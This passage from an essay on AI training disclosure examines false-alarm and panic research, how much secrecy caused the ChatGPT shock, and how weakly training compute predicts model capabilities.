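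For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010 in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, usually within a few weeks, and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. The team estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of acting. People didn't seem to know the ratio, though. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, when the true ratio in most areas was over 50%. Their impression of how common false alarms were did not predict their behaviour.

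Only 11% of the people the team tried to reach took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result. They also noted that most earlier disaster research, including studies of hurricanes and floods, had found no such effect.

Lim and colleagues used a larger sample and came to the opposite conclusion, that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown". In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States, and matched the answers to each county's record. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to heed the next warning, while 44% said it would make them more critical of that warning.

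These surveys relied on self-reports, and on average the participants lived in counties where nearly 90% of warnings had been false. About 30% lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. The counties may therefore have differed too little for an effect to show. The deaths that Simmons and Sutter counted are stronger evidence than survey answers, so the cry wolf effect is probably real, at least for tornadoes. But it is far from a collapse in trust, since participants in the 2016 surveys thought that only about 39% of warnings in their area were false.

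The false-alarm effect is a reason to choose warnings carefully, not to give them up. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size on casualties. They inferred that the weather service could not save lives by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms.

The timing of a warning may matter as much as its accuracy. Black and Ashley (2011) describe an earlier finding by Simmons and Sutter that tornado warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while longer ones were associated with more deaths than no warning. One possible explanation is that people decide the warning was false when no tornado soon follows. Ten months' notice of an AI model would leave far more time for such doubts. The comparison is loose, but it is a reason to prefer regular reports,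 like those Charnock and colleagues propose, to a single announcement at the start of training.

People may also be less willing to forgive false alarms from AI companies than from weather forecasters. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them mentioned lies. An AI company that warns that its next model may be dangerous is also advertising the model's power, so people have more reason to suspect its motives than those of the weather service, which has nothing to sell.

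### Whether the public panics

Those who worry about premature alarm also assume that frightened people behave badly. Sociologists who study disasters mostly disagree. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, reviewed about 50 years of research and concluded that people often feel terror but rarely lose control. E. L. Quarantelli, a founder of the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had turned up only a few marginal cases of anything like panic. Clarke had no full statistical survey of disasters and relied partly on expert judgement like Quarantelli's.

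In one of Clarke's cases, 165 people died in a fire at a Kentucky supper club in 1977. When staff told the customers to leave, most queued calmly at the exits. Clarke thought more would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

Officials nevertheless expect panic and withhold information because of it. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, representatives of the power company understated the danger to "ease the level of panic and concern". Delaney and Acharya use the same accident as an example of a shock that led to harsh regulation, which the company's reticence did not prevent. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) argued that leaders had been just as wrong to fear mass panic over COVID-19. People were afraid, but there was no looting or unrest when cities in China, Europe and the United States locked down.

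In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) suggested that elites can fear panic, cause it and panic themselves. One of their examples was the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, when officials withheld information from journalists because they feared widespread panic. The resulting coverage was often shallow and contradictory, and the lack of information itself alarmed people. Clarke and Chess called their argument "evocative, not definitive", so it is better evidence that elites can panic than of how often they do.

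This research doesn't rule out an overreaction to AI. A person fleeing a fire is in a very different situation from a legislator who votes for a bad law months after a frightening headline. Clarke accepts that there are "moral panics", in which societies overreact to things such as drugs or witches, and a rushed ban on AI would be closer to a moral panic than to a flight from a fire. Investors can take fright too. In January 2025, attention to the low training cost published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. Still, if officials and investors are the people most likely to overreact, hiding information from schools and job centres does little to prevent overreaction.

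Emergency planners have mostly concluded that leaders should speak openly. *Panel urges leaders to be forthright and open* (2004) reports that a working group on bioterrorism told governors, mayors and health officials not to withhold information for fear of panic. Clarke adds that false reassurance also does harm. The US Army promised to release no chemicals while destroying its chemical weapons stockpile, but then released mustard gas and sarin. After the Army insisted that nobody had been in danger, many people stopped trusting its promises. Silence about AI could do similar damage if the public later found out what a company had known.

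### Silence with hints, and commercial motives

AI companies are rarely as silent as this argument requires. They keep the details of their models private but talk about how powerful future models will be, and outsiders can't check these claims. In February 2019, EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers from GPT-2 without backing up the hints. It left open whether OpenAI had been right to withhold the model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Critics similarly accused Anthropic of hype over Mythos in 2026.

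In the same article, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, explained the fuss by saying that developers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create some because none existed. The purpose is respectable, but it required publicity, so it doesn't support the idea that secrecy keeps people calm.

A company that wanted to prevent hype would have to keep quiet about capabilities as well as compute. If it talks up its next model but refuses to give any figures, people spread rumours. Publishing a compute figure could calm them, for example by showing that a much-discussed model is only modestly larger than the last one, but an enormous figure could add to the hype.

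Commercial interest explains much of the secrecy, without any need to assume that companies want to keep the public calm. OpenAI named competition before safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4, and some of those details would interest a rival but are unlikely to alarm the public. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a set of transparency grades for GPT-4, gave the company no point on one indicator because it had not disclosed whether it added synthetic data to its training set.

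Secrecy that protects a company's profits can also slow its rivals, so a commercial motive doesn't make the fear of racing false. But the motive gives AI companies a reason to keep quiet even if they think disclosure is harmless, so their silence is weak evidence that they believe it would harm society. Outsiders could learn more from how the companies deal with governments, because a company worried about rivals or public alarm can still brief officials in confidence.

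## Whether hidden training caused the ChatGPT shock

Both supporters and opponents of more disclosure about AI training cite ChatGPT. Supporters say a powerful technology arrived without notice and left schools and regulators scrambling. Opponents cite the same scramble as an example of how people react to a burst of AI news. ChatGPT supports the case for disclosure only if the shock came from facts that OpenAI had withheld, and much of what happened in 2022 suggests that it didn't. The opponents' use of the example assumes that people overreacted, but fewer responses were overreactions than one might expect.

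### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that the model finished training in early 2022. Most of a year passed before the launch, and for much of that time OpenAI was selling the series rather than keeping it secret. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, says the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Developers used them through an API, which lets one program send text to another and get an answer back.

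OpenAI was less open about the models it was selling. On 6 December, AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as an update that the company "had not previously announced". Developers knew the models by product names such as text-davinci-002. Accounts even differ on which model was the basis for InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that OpenAI released in January 2022. AIwire calls it a version of GPT-3, while Heaven calls it a version of GPT-3.5.

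The chatbot itself was private for a shorter time. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman told Heaven that the company had tested earlier versions with outside users for a few months. GPT-4 was already in development, and The Verge (2024) reports that staff debated waiting for it. In mid-November, Schulman decided to launch ChatGPT on November 30.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In the launch post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and it included no figure for training compute. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the chatbot an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022). Many employees didn't notice the launch, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use ChatGPT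 in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. *Inside OpenAI* (Orosz, 2023) reports 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and 100 million weekly users by 6 November.

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot for its search engine. Many people assumed that it ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing used "one of our next-generation models", customised for search. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat ran on it, which meant that some members of the public had been using GPT-4 for five weeks without knowing it.

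### What institutions did

Five reactions from those months come up most often.

| Reaction | Start | End | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's internal alarm | December 2022 | No clear end; Google opened its own chatbot to the public on 21 March 2023 | No |
| New York City schools' block | First week of January 2023 | 18 May 2023 | Yes |
| Open letter asking for a six-month pause | 22 March 2023 | The pause would have ended in late September 2023 | Developers never adopted it |
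| Italy's temporary ban | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | Yes, once OpenAI met conditions |
| New EU rules for general-purpose models | Spring 2023 | Provisional agreement on 9 December 2023 | No, they became law |

The evidence of surprise is clearest in New York, where the country's largest school district blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in the first week of January (Klein, 2023). Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it (Education Week, 2023). David Banks, the New York chancellor, later announced a change of course in an essay titled *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (Banks, 2023). He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for teachers and pupils, but that the initial caution was justified.

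The block was milder than it sounded. Schools could request access, as they could for YouTube and Netflix, and the block did not cover pupils' phones on other networks or their computers at home. It was therefore easy to undo, but it also can't have done much to stop cheating on homework. Some experts told Klein at the time that it would be a huge mistake for other districts to copy it. By Banks's count, this change to a web filter led to more than 1,000 news articles.

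There is much less evidence that surprise at the technology drove the Italian ban. The data protection authority acted after a data breach at OpenAI, the Associated Press (2023) reported. *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023) gives the authority's reasons: OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate personal information and did not check users' ages. In February the same authority had banned Replika, a companion chatbot, for mishandling data and failing to protect children, according to The Verge. The authority was doing its usual work, although ChatGPT's sudden popularity probably made it a higher priority.

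On 12 April the authority set conditions for lifting the ban, to be met by 30 April. ChatGPT was back on 28 April (Fortune, 2023). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with producing, within weeks, a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training, and an age check. It describes the underlying violations as hard to contest.

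The ban also disrupted programmers' work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered, and more Italians began using tools to bypass the block. This early estimate was made while the ban was still in force. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) gives reasons to have expected no effect, since Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

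Later events do not settle whether the ban was proportionate. In November 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's appeal on 18 March 2026 and annulled the fine, but only on jurisdictional grounds, according to PPC Land (2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and as of March 2026 none had issued a final decision about the launch period. This series of investigations without final decisions looks more like a rush of attention than the Italian ban alone does.

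Google's alarm over ChatGPT had little to do with ignorance of the technology. Google already had LaMDA, a conversational model so fluent that one of the company's researchers, Blake Lemoine, had publicly called it sentient. It seems to have misjudged how much people wanted such a product. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and a factual error in Bard's promotional material helped wipe about $100 billion off the parent company's market value. Google's response was hasty, but the threat to its main business was real.

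The pause letter is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published it eight days after the launch of GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The timing and the choice of GPT-4 as the limit suggest that the new model prompted the letter. But the signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had followed AI for decades, so they were not reacting to a first encounter with a chatbot. No leading developer paused, so the letter did little economic harm. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched xAI that July. Whether the request was excessive depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models could have been.

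The change to EU law lasted longest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules aimed mainly at particular uses of AI, such as hiring. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. In mid-April 2023, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* reported that the law would certainly cover models like ChatGPT, but that nobody yet knew how. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. According to the law firm Linklaters, that position would have required developers of foundation models, the large models beneath products like ChatGPT, to assess and reduce risks and register the models before release.

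However, the member states' negotiators had started drafting rules for general-purpose AI in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. The Council of the EU (2022), which represents those states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release and too soon for the chatbot to have shaped it. According to *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation*, both the Council's text and the Parliament's dealt with general-purpose systems. Surprise at ChatGPT probably made the rules stricter and more specific, but did not prompt them.

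The final rules were not obviously a panic measure either, since negotiators took another six months after the Parliament's vote to agree on them. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reported that the December deal would require all developers of general-purpose AI to meet basic transparency requirements unless their models were free and open-source. The law, which EU legislators had toughened after the ChatGPT shock, also imposes further duties on the most capable models, and it presumes that a model is in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

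### How far AI researchers changed their forecasts

Schools and legislators might have been surprised just because they hadn't been paying attention. That explanation is less likely for AI researchers, and two surveys, one from before ChatGPT's release and one from after, give a rough idea of how much they changed their minds.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences and received 738 replies (17%) between 12 June and 3 August 2022. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2059, which the survey team later corrected to 2060.

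For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked the same question between 11 and 24 October 2023. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, from authors at six publication venues. The date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2029 | 2027 |
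| 50% chance of the same | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can fully automate every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

That is a large shift, given that the 50% date for all tasks had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found similar stability in a 2019 survey, although researchers had by then become more optimistic about some nearer goals. Between 2016 and 2019, the date by which they expected an AI to write a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Researchers had noticed progress in language models well before ChatGPT, but had not concluded that machines would soon match people at everything.

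I trust the direction of the change more than the dates. The 2023 forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" are 69 years apart, though the two mean nearly the same thing. The wording of the question also mattered a lot. The answers implied even odds in 34 years when the team asked how likely the milestone was by certain years, but 17 years when it asked for the year at which the odds would be even. Even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The wider range of conferences doesn't seem to explain the shift, since researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to the rest.

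The change in researchers' expectations can't all be attributed to ChatGPT. GPT-4, Bard and the first two versions of Claude also came out in the 14 months between the surveys, and the surveys can't separate their effects. Expectations for specific tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers predicted earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. If ChatGPT had revealed hidden capabilities, these dates would probably have moved more, even though most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away and so had less room to move.

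### If OpenAI had published its training compute

Publishing GPT-3.5's training compute when the model finished training in early 2022 would probably not, on its own, have prepared the public for ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported in 2020 that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. In April 2022 Google reported that PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times as much. Specialists noticed these disclosures, but school districts did not begin revising their homework policies in response.

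A third figure probably would not have worked better. To predict from a FLOP count that pupils would use the model for their essays, an official in New York would have had to know how capable a model of that scale would be, then guess that OpenAI would make it easy to use and free. OpenAI made the final decision to launch ChatGPT only about two weeks before the release. A demonstration of essay writing would have been far more useful than a compute figure, and anyone who opened an OpenAI account could already have arranged one.

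The extra time would have helped the district. The chancellor's new policy came 169 days after ChatGPT launched. If the district needed roughly that long, it would have had to start in mid-June 2022, when the models were already on sale, to be ready on 30 November. But it spent part of those 169 days consulting teachers who were already using the chatbot in class, which it could not have done with only a number to go on.

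The Italian authority would not have acted differently, because its complaints concerned personal data and children. Secrecy did play a part in its case, since it objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data. If OpenAI had clearly described its training data in early 2022, the dispute might have started sooner, perhaps before millions of Italians were using ChatGPT. This is a reason to disclose training data, but it doesn't support disclosing compute.

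Google had already trained a larger language model than GPT-3 and understood what scale could do. The training compute figure might even have reassured Google by showing that OpenAI's advantage lay in something other than scale. Drafters in Brussels were the most likely to have found the figure useful. They were working on general-purpose AI throughout 2022 and might have used a commercial model's compute to decide which systems deserved special rules. Even so, they would have needed several such figures to set a threshold, and what surprised people in 2023 was ChatGPT's popularity.

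AI researchers might have adjusted their forecasts a little. But PaLM's details were public two months before the 2022 survey began, and the combined forecast was still within a year of the 2016 one.

Publishing a compute figure for GPT-3.5 would probably have changed very little. Regular disclosure might have taught journalists and civil servants to interpret such figures, but a single release can't show whether it would have. The examples of GPT-3 and PaLM suggest it would have taken a long time.

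### Interface, inattention or secrecy

If compute wasn't the missing information, three other explanations for the shock are plausible. They differ on who should have been surprised.

A model of much the same ability had attracted little notice without the free chat interface, as we would expect if the interface was responsible. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from the earlier models on standard benchmarks, but was more accessible and usable. Leike said it was not fundamentally more capable. The interface in this sense includes OpenAI's training of the model on conversations as well as the text box. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said this conversational data had a big positive effect. Part of the shock therefore came from a real improvement that mostly did not show up in the benchmarks of the time.

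The interface mattered more because the public had not been paying attention to language models. For most of 2022 anyone could have paid to use a closely related model, but few people outside the software industry did. Journalists had covered Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, and DeepMind had described its chatbot Sparrow, but readers could not try either one. As Heaven points out, OpenAI had not pitched its earlier versions to the public. Most people would probably have ignored a warning about language models in early 2022, as they ignored other technology news.

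ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI's staff, who knew the company's secrets. Leike said of it, "honestly, we don't understand". This suggests that secrecy was not the main cause of the shock, since OpenAI couldn't have warned anyone about a reception it didn't expect.

This is good evidence, but it proves less than it seems to, because the staff were surprised that so many people wanted the chatbot, while the public was surprised by what it could do. Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the staff work on these models so much that they forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. Earlier demonstrations are meant to close that gap between staff and outsiders. OpenAI also had some hints about demand. The Verge reports that about 10% of an early test group used the chatbot every day, and that two company founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The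 team only later saw this as a sign of staying power.

Even people who forecast AI as a hobby find public attention hard to predict. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the previous year's exercise were about right on benchmark scores but overestimated how prominent AI would be in public debate. In 2022, OpenAI's staff underestimated how much public attention ChatGPT would get.

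ChatGPT shocked people mostly because of its interface, and the interface surprised them because they had not been paying attention. Secrecy contributed less. OpenAI tested the chatbot privately for a few months and was vague about which models it was selling, which made its work harder to follow for people who were trying to. Opening the test to more people in the autumn would have given schools perhaps two months of warning, but it would also have amounted to launching ChatGPT two months early.

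### Why GPT-4 is a better example of secrecy

The public had no access to GPT-4 until Bing Chat, about half a year after OpenAI finished training it, so inattention can't explain why people didn't know about the model during that time. The interface can't explain much either, since many people already used ChatGPT and the change was in the underlying model.

An announcement of the stronger model in the summer of 2022 might have reached only specialists. After ChatGPT's release on 30 November, the public was interested, but OpenAI didn't talk about the model for another 104 days. A law school that tested ChatGPT in January 2023 could not have known that OpenAI already had a model that would do far better on the bar exam.

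Several groups might have used earlier notice:

- AI researchers finished answering the 2022 survey on 3 August, the month in which GPT-4 finished training. Had they seen its exam results that autumn, some would probably have revised their forecasts months before they did.
- EU member states did not settle their position on the AI Act until 6 December. With a description of GPT-4's abilities in October, their officials could have considered tougher rules for general-purpose models, instead of leaving so much for the Parliament to add in the spring.
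- Schools and universities were already writing rules for ChatGPT in January and February, and could have written them with a better model in mind.
- The people behind the pause letter could have made their case before GPT-4 was on the market.

None of this is certain. Officials in Brussels might have treated a company's claims about an unreleased model as advertising, and the pause letter might have failed just as completely in November. An earlier announcement might also have alarmed Google sooner, and OpenAI's forecasters had advised quieter publicity to avoid speeding up the race. But in each case, unlike that of GPT-3.5's compute, an identifiable group was already working on the problem and lacked a relevant fact that OpenAI had.

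Knowing GPT-4's training compute would have helped most of these groups less than knowing its exam results, but it would have made the pause letter's later proposal easier to apply. The letter proposed a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and outsiders could not turn that into a limit on the size of a training run without knowing how much compute GPT-4 had used.

It is less clear how much of the reaction in the spring of 2023 was to GPT-4. Italy's ban began 17 days after GPT-4's launch, but the authority's complaints applied equally to the older model. The European Parliament was already revising its text. Only the pause letter was clearly about GPT-4. ChatGPT may also have made GPT-4 less of a shock, because by March people had spent three and a half months with a weaker chatbot. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT called this approach "iterative deployment", which means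 releasing systems in steps and learning from each one. By releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI unintentionally gave the public a better warning about GPT-4 than it had by selling GPT-3.5 to developers.

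## How well training scale predicts what a model can do

If OpenAI had published GPT-4's training compute in August 2022, a law school or an official in Brussels could have used the figure as a warning only by working out from it what the model could do. Researchers can predict a model's pretraining loss well from its compute, but it is much harder to predict from that loss whether the model will have a particular ability, such as passing a bar exam. This became harder still from late 2024, when developers began to get large gains from reinforcement learning.

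### From compute to loss

In its simplest form, a scaling law is

loss = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because even a perfect model could not always guess the next word. A sets the size of the part that compute can reduce, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate the three constants by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses at each level of compute. They then extend the curve to the size of run they are planning.

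As an example, take E = 1.70, α = 0.15 and A = 1,194. The values of E and α are close to those implied by a well-known DeepMind paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), and the value of A simply gives round results. A developer who raises compute tenfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, would get

loss at 10²⁴ FLOP = 1.70 + 0.30 = 2.00

loss at 10²⁵ FLOP = 1.70 + 0.21 = 1.91

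The reducible part of the loss falls by 29%, but the total loss falls by only about 4%. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.5% to 14.8%. Halving the reducible part would take about a hundred times as much compute.

OpenAI's early forecast of GPT-4's final loss was accurate, so the method works for a developer. An outsider who knows only C can't make the same forecast, because A and α depend on the model's design and training data, which companies keep private and keep improving. Loss also depends on the test text. Anthropic's first Claude had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's own test, which can't be compared directly with GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies use different data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

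### From loss to abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, pointed out that loss falls predictably with scale, so companies can invest in larger models with some confidence that they will be better. But they also noted that nobody can say in advance what the larger models will be better at. Their clearest example was three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Tests of only the smaller models would have given little reason to expect this.

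Smooth progress can produce such a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose a model must get 20 steps right in a row, and that its chance of success at each step is independent of the others:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model improves steadily at each step, but anyone who grades only the final answer sees almost nothing and then a rapid rise.

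Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, which hides changes in rare skills. If a skill mattered for one token in 10,000, and the model's probability for those tokens rose from 1% to 90%, the overall loss would fall by (ln 90) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.00045. That is roughly 1/200 of the fall in the tenfold example above and too small to notice on a chart, even though the model would have gone from nearly useless at the skill to good at it.

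*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called such jumps emergent. An ability counts as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came mostly from how the tests were scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When GPT-3 models got partial credit for arithmetic, based on how many digits were wrong, the jump became a smooth curve.

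Scoring with partial credit shows that the ability was growing all along, which is encouraging for forecasters. But a bank whose software has a flaw needs to know whether a model can complete the whole attack, not just most of its steps. The smooth curve also helps only if someone has chosen the right task and scoring method before the large model exists.

Four years later the problem remains. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes a report by OpenAI that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, but the summary does not indicate what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI,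 that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is probably an exaggeration, but no published forecast from before 2026 seems to have tied breakthroughs in mathematics to a loss of 0.76.

### How far off the forecasts have been

Forecasters do better when they predict results on a particular test, but they still make errors. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of short programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The prediction was nearly right, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI also reported that its models had got worse on another test as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

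More recent work on pretrained models also predicts loss from scale, then score from loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a set of small models using about 1% of the compute of the two larger models whose scores they wanted to predict. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests and off by an average of about 7 points on four others.

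Those were favourable conditions, since the team controlled the training of every model. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data on how test scores change with scale and found a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the set-up, such as measuring loss on a different body of text, could alter the pattern completely. Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) warn against blindly trusting loss even to choose between two models, presenting evidence that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one.

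Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or code editor, are harder to forecast because so much depends on what happens after pretraining. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best result a developer had announced by then was about 81%, which is close for a forecast made almost a year ahead. But the forecast was based on models' release dates and people's ratings of chatbots, so it didn't require knowing any developer's training compute.

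Trends in time can break too. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, in terms of how long they take a skilled person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025. The trend until then had been a doubling every seven months. Someone who extended it for a year would have predicted

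1.5 hours × 2^(12/7) ≈ 4.9 hours

A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 2.4, because the doubling time had shortened to roughly four months. An underestimate is more worrying than an overestimate for a regulator deciding how fast to write a rule.

### When the smaller run produced the better model

Until 2024, training compute was a reasonable guide to which of a company's models was the strongest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had increased it about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. The pattern ended with GPT-5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

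The explanation is how OpenAI divided its computing between the stages of training. Most earlier language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later stages. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and extra reinforcement learning began to improve performance far more than before. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could spend $20 million and $2 million instead, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI cautions that this estimate is rough and based on limited data, and that the reduction varies from test to test.

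OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the computing power for experiments, when Anthropic's models were better than its own at programming.

Belfield wanted officials to compare a company's forecast of a model's capability with the size of the training run. An official who did this for GPT-5 in the spring of 2025 would have expected a weaker model than GPT-4.5. A warning system triggered by a set amount of compute would have raised a false alarm over GPT-4.5, which brought no significant increase in risk, and might then have missed GPT-5.

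GPT-5 was not the only exception. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. The compute used in the largest runs had meanwhile been growing fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by more than 50 over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger models, but it did not clearly beat the best models from rival companies.

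Epoch AI found that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Anyone who relied on the compute of the leading models would have predicted a slowdown.

A published compute figure for a finished model also leaves out most of the computing that went into it. Before the final run, a company tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic training data and trains models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, although the MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one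 video model. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a long final run does, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher.

Much of what makes the next model better comes from the 90% of research computing spent outside the final training run. If a company's experiments uncover a more efficient method, the final run may shrink while the model improves. This is probably what happened with GPT-5, because OpenAI's total research computing was growing, to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Total research spending would have correctly indicated a better model, even though the final run shrank.

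Epoch AI expected training compute to become a better guide to capability again. Developers had been increasing the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold every four months, and once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total training compute, it can't keep growing unless the total grows too. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

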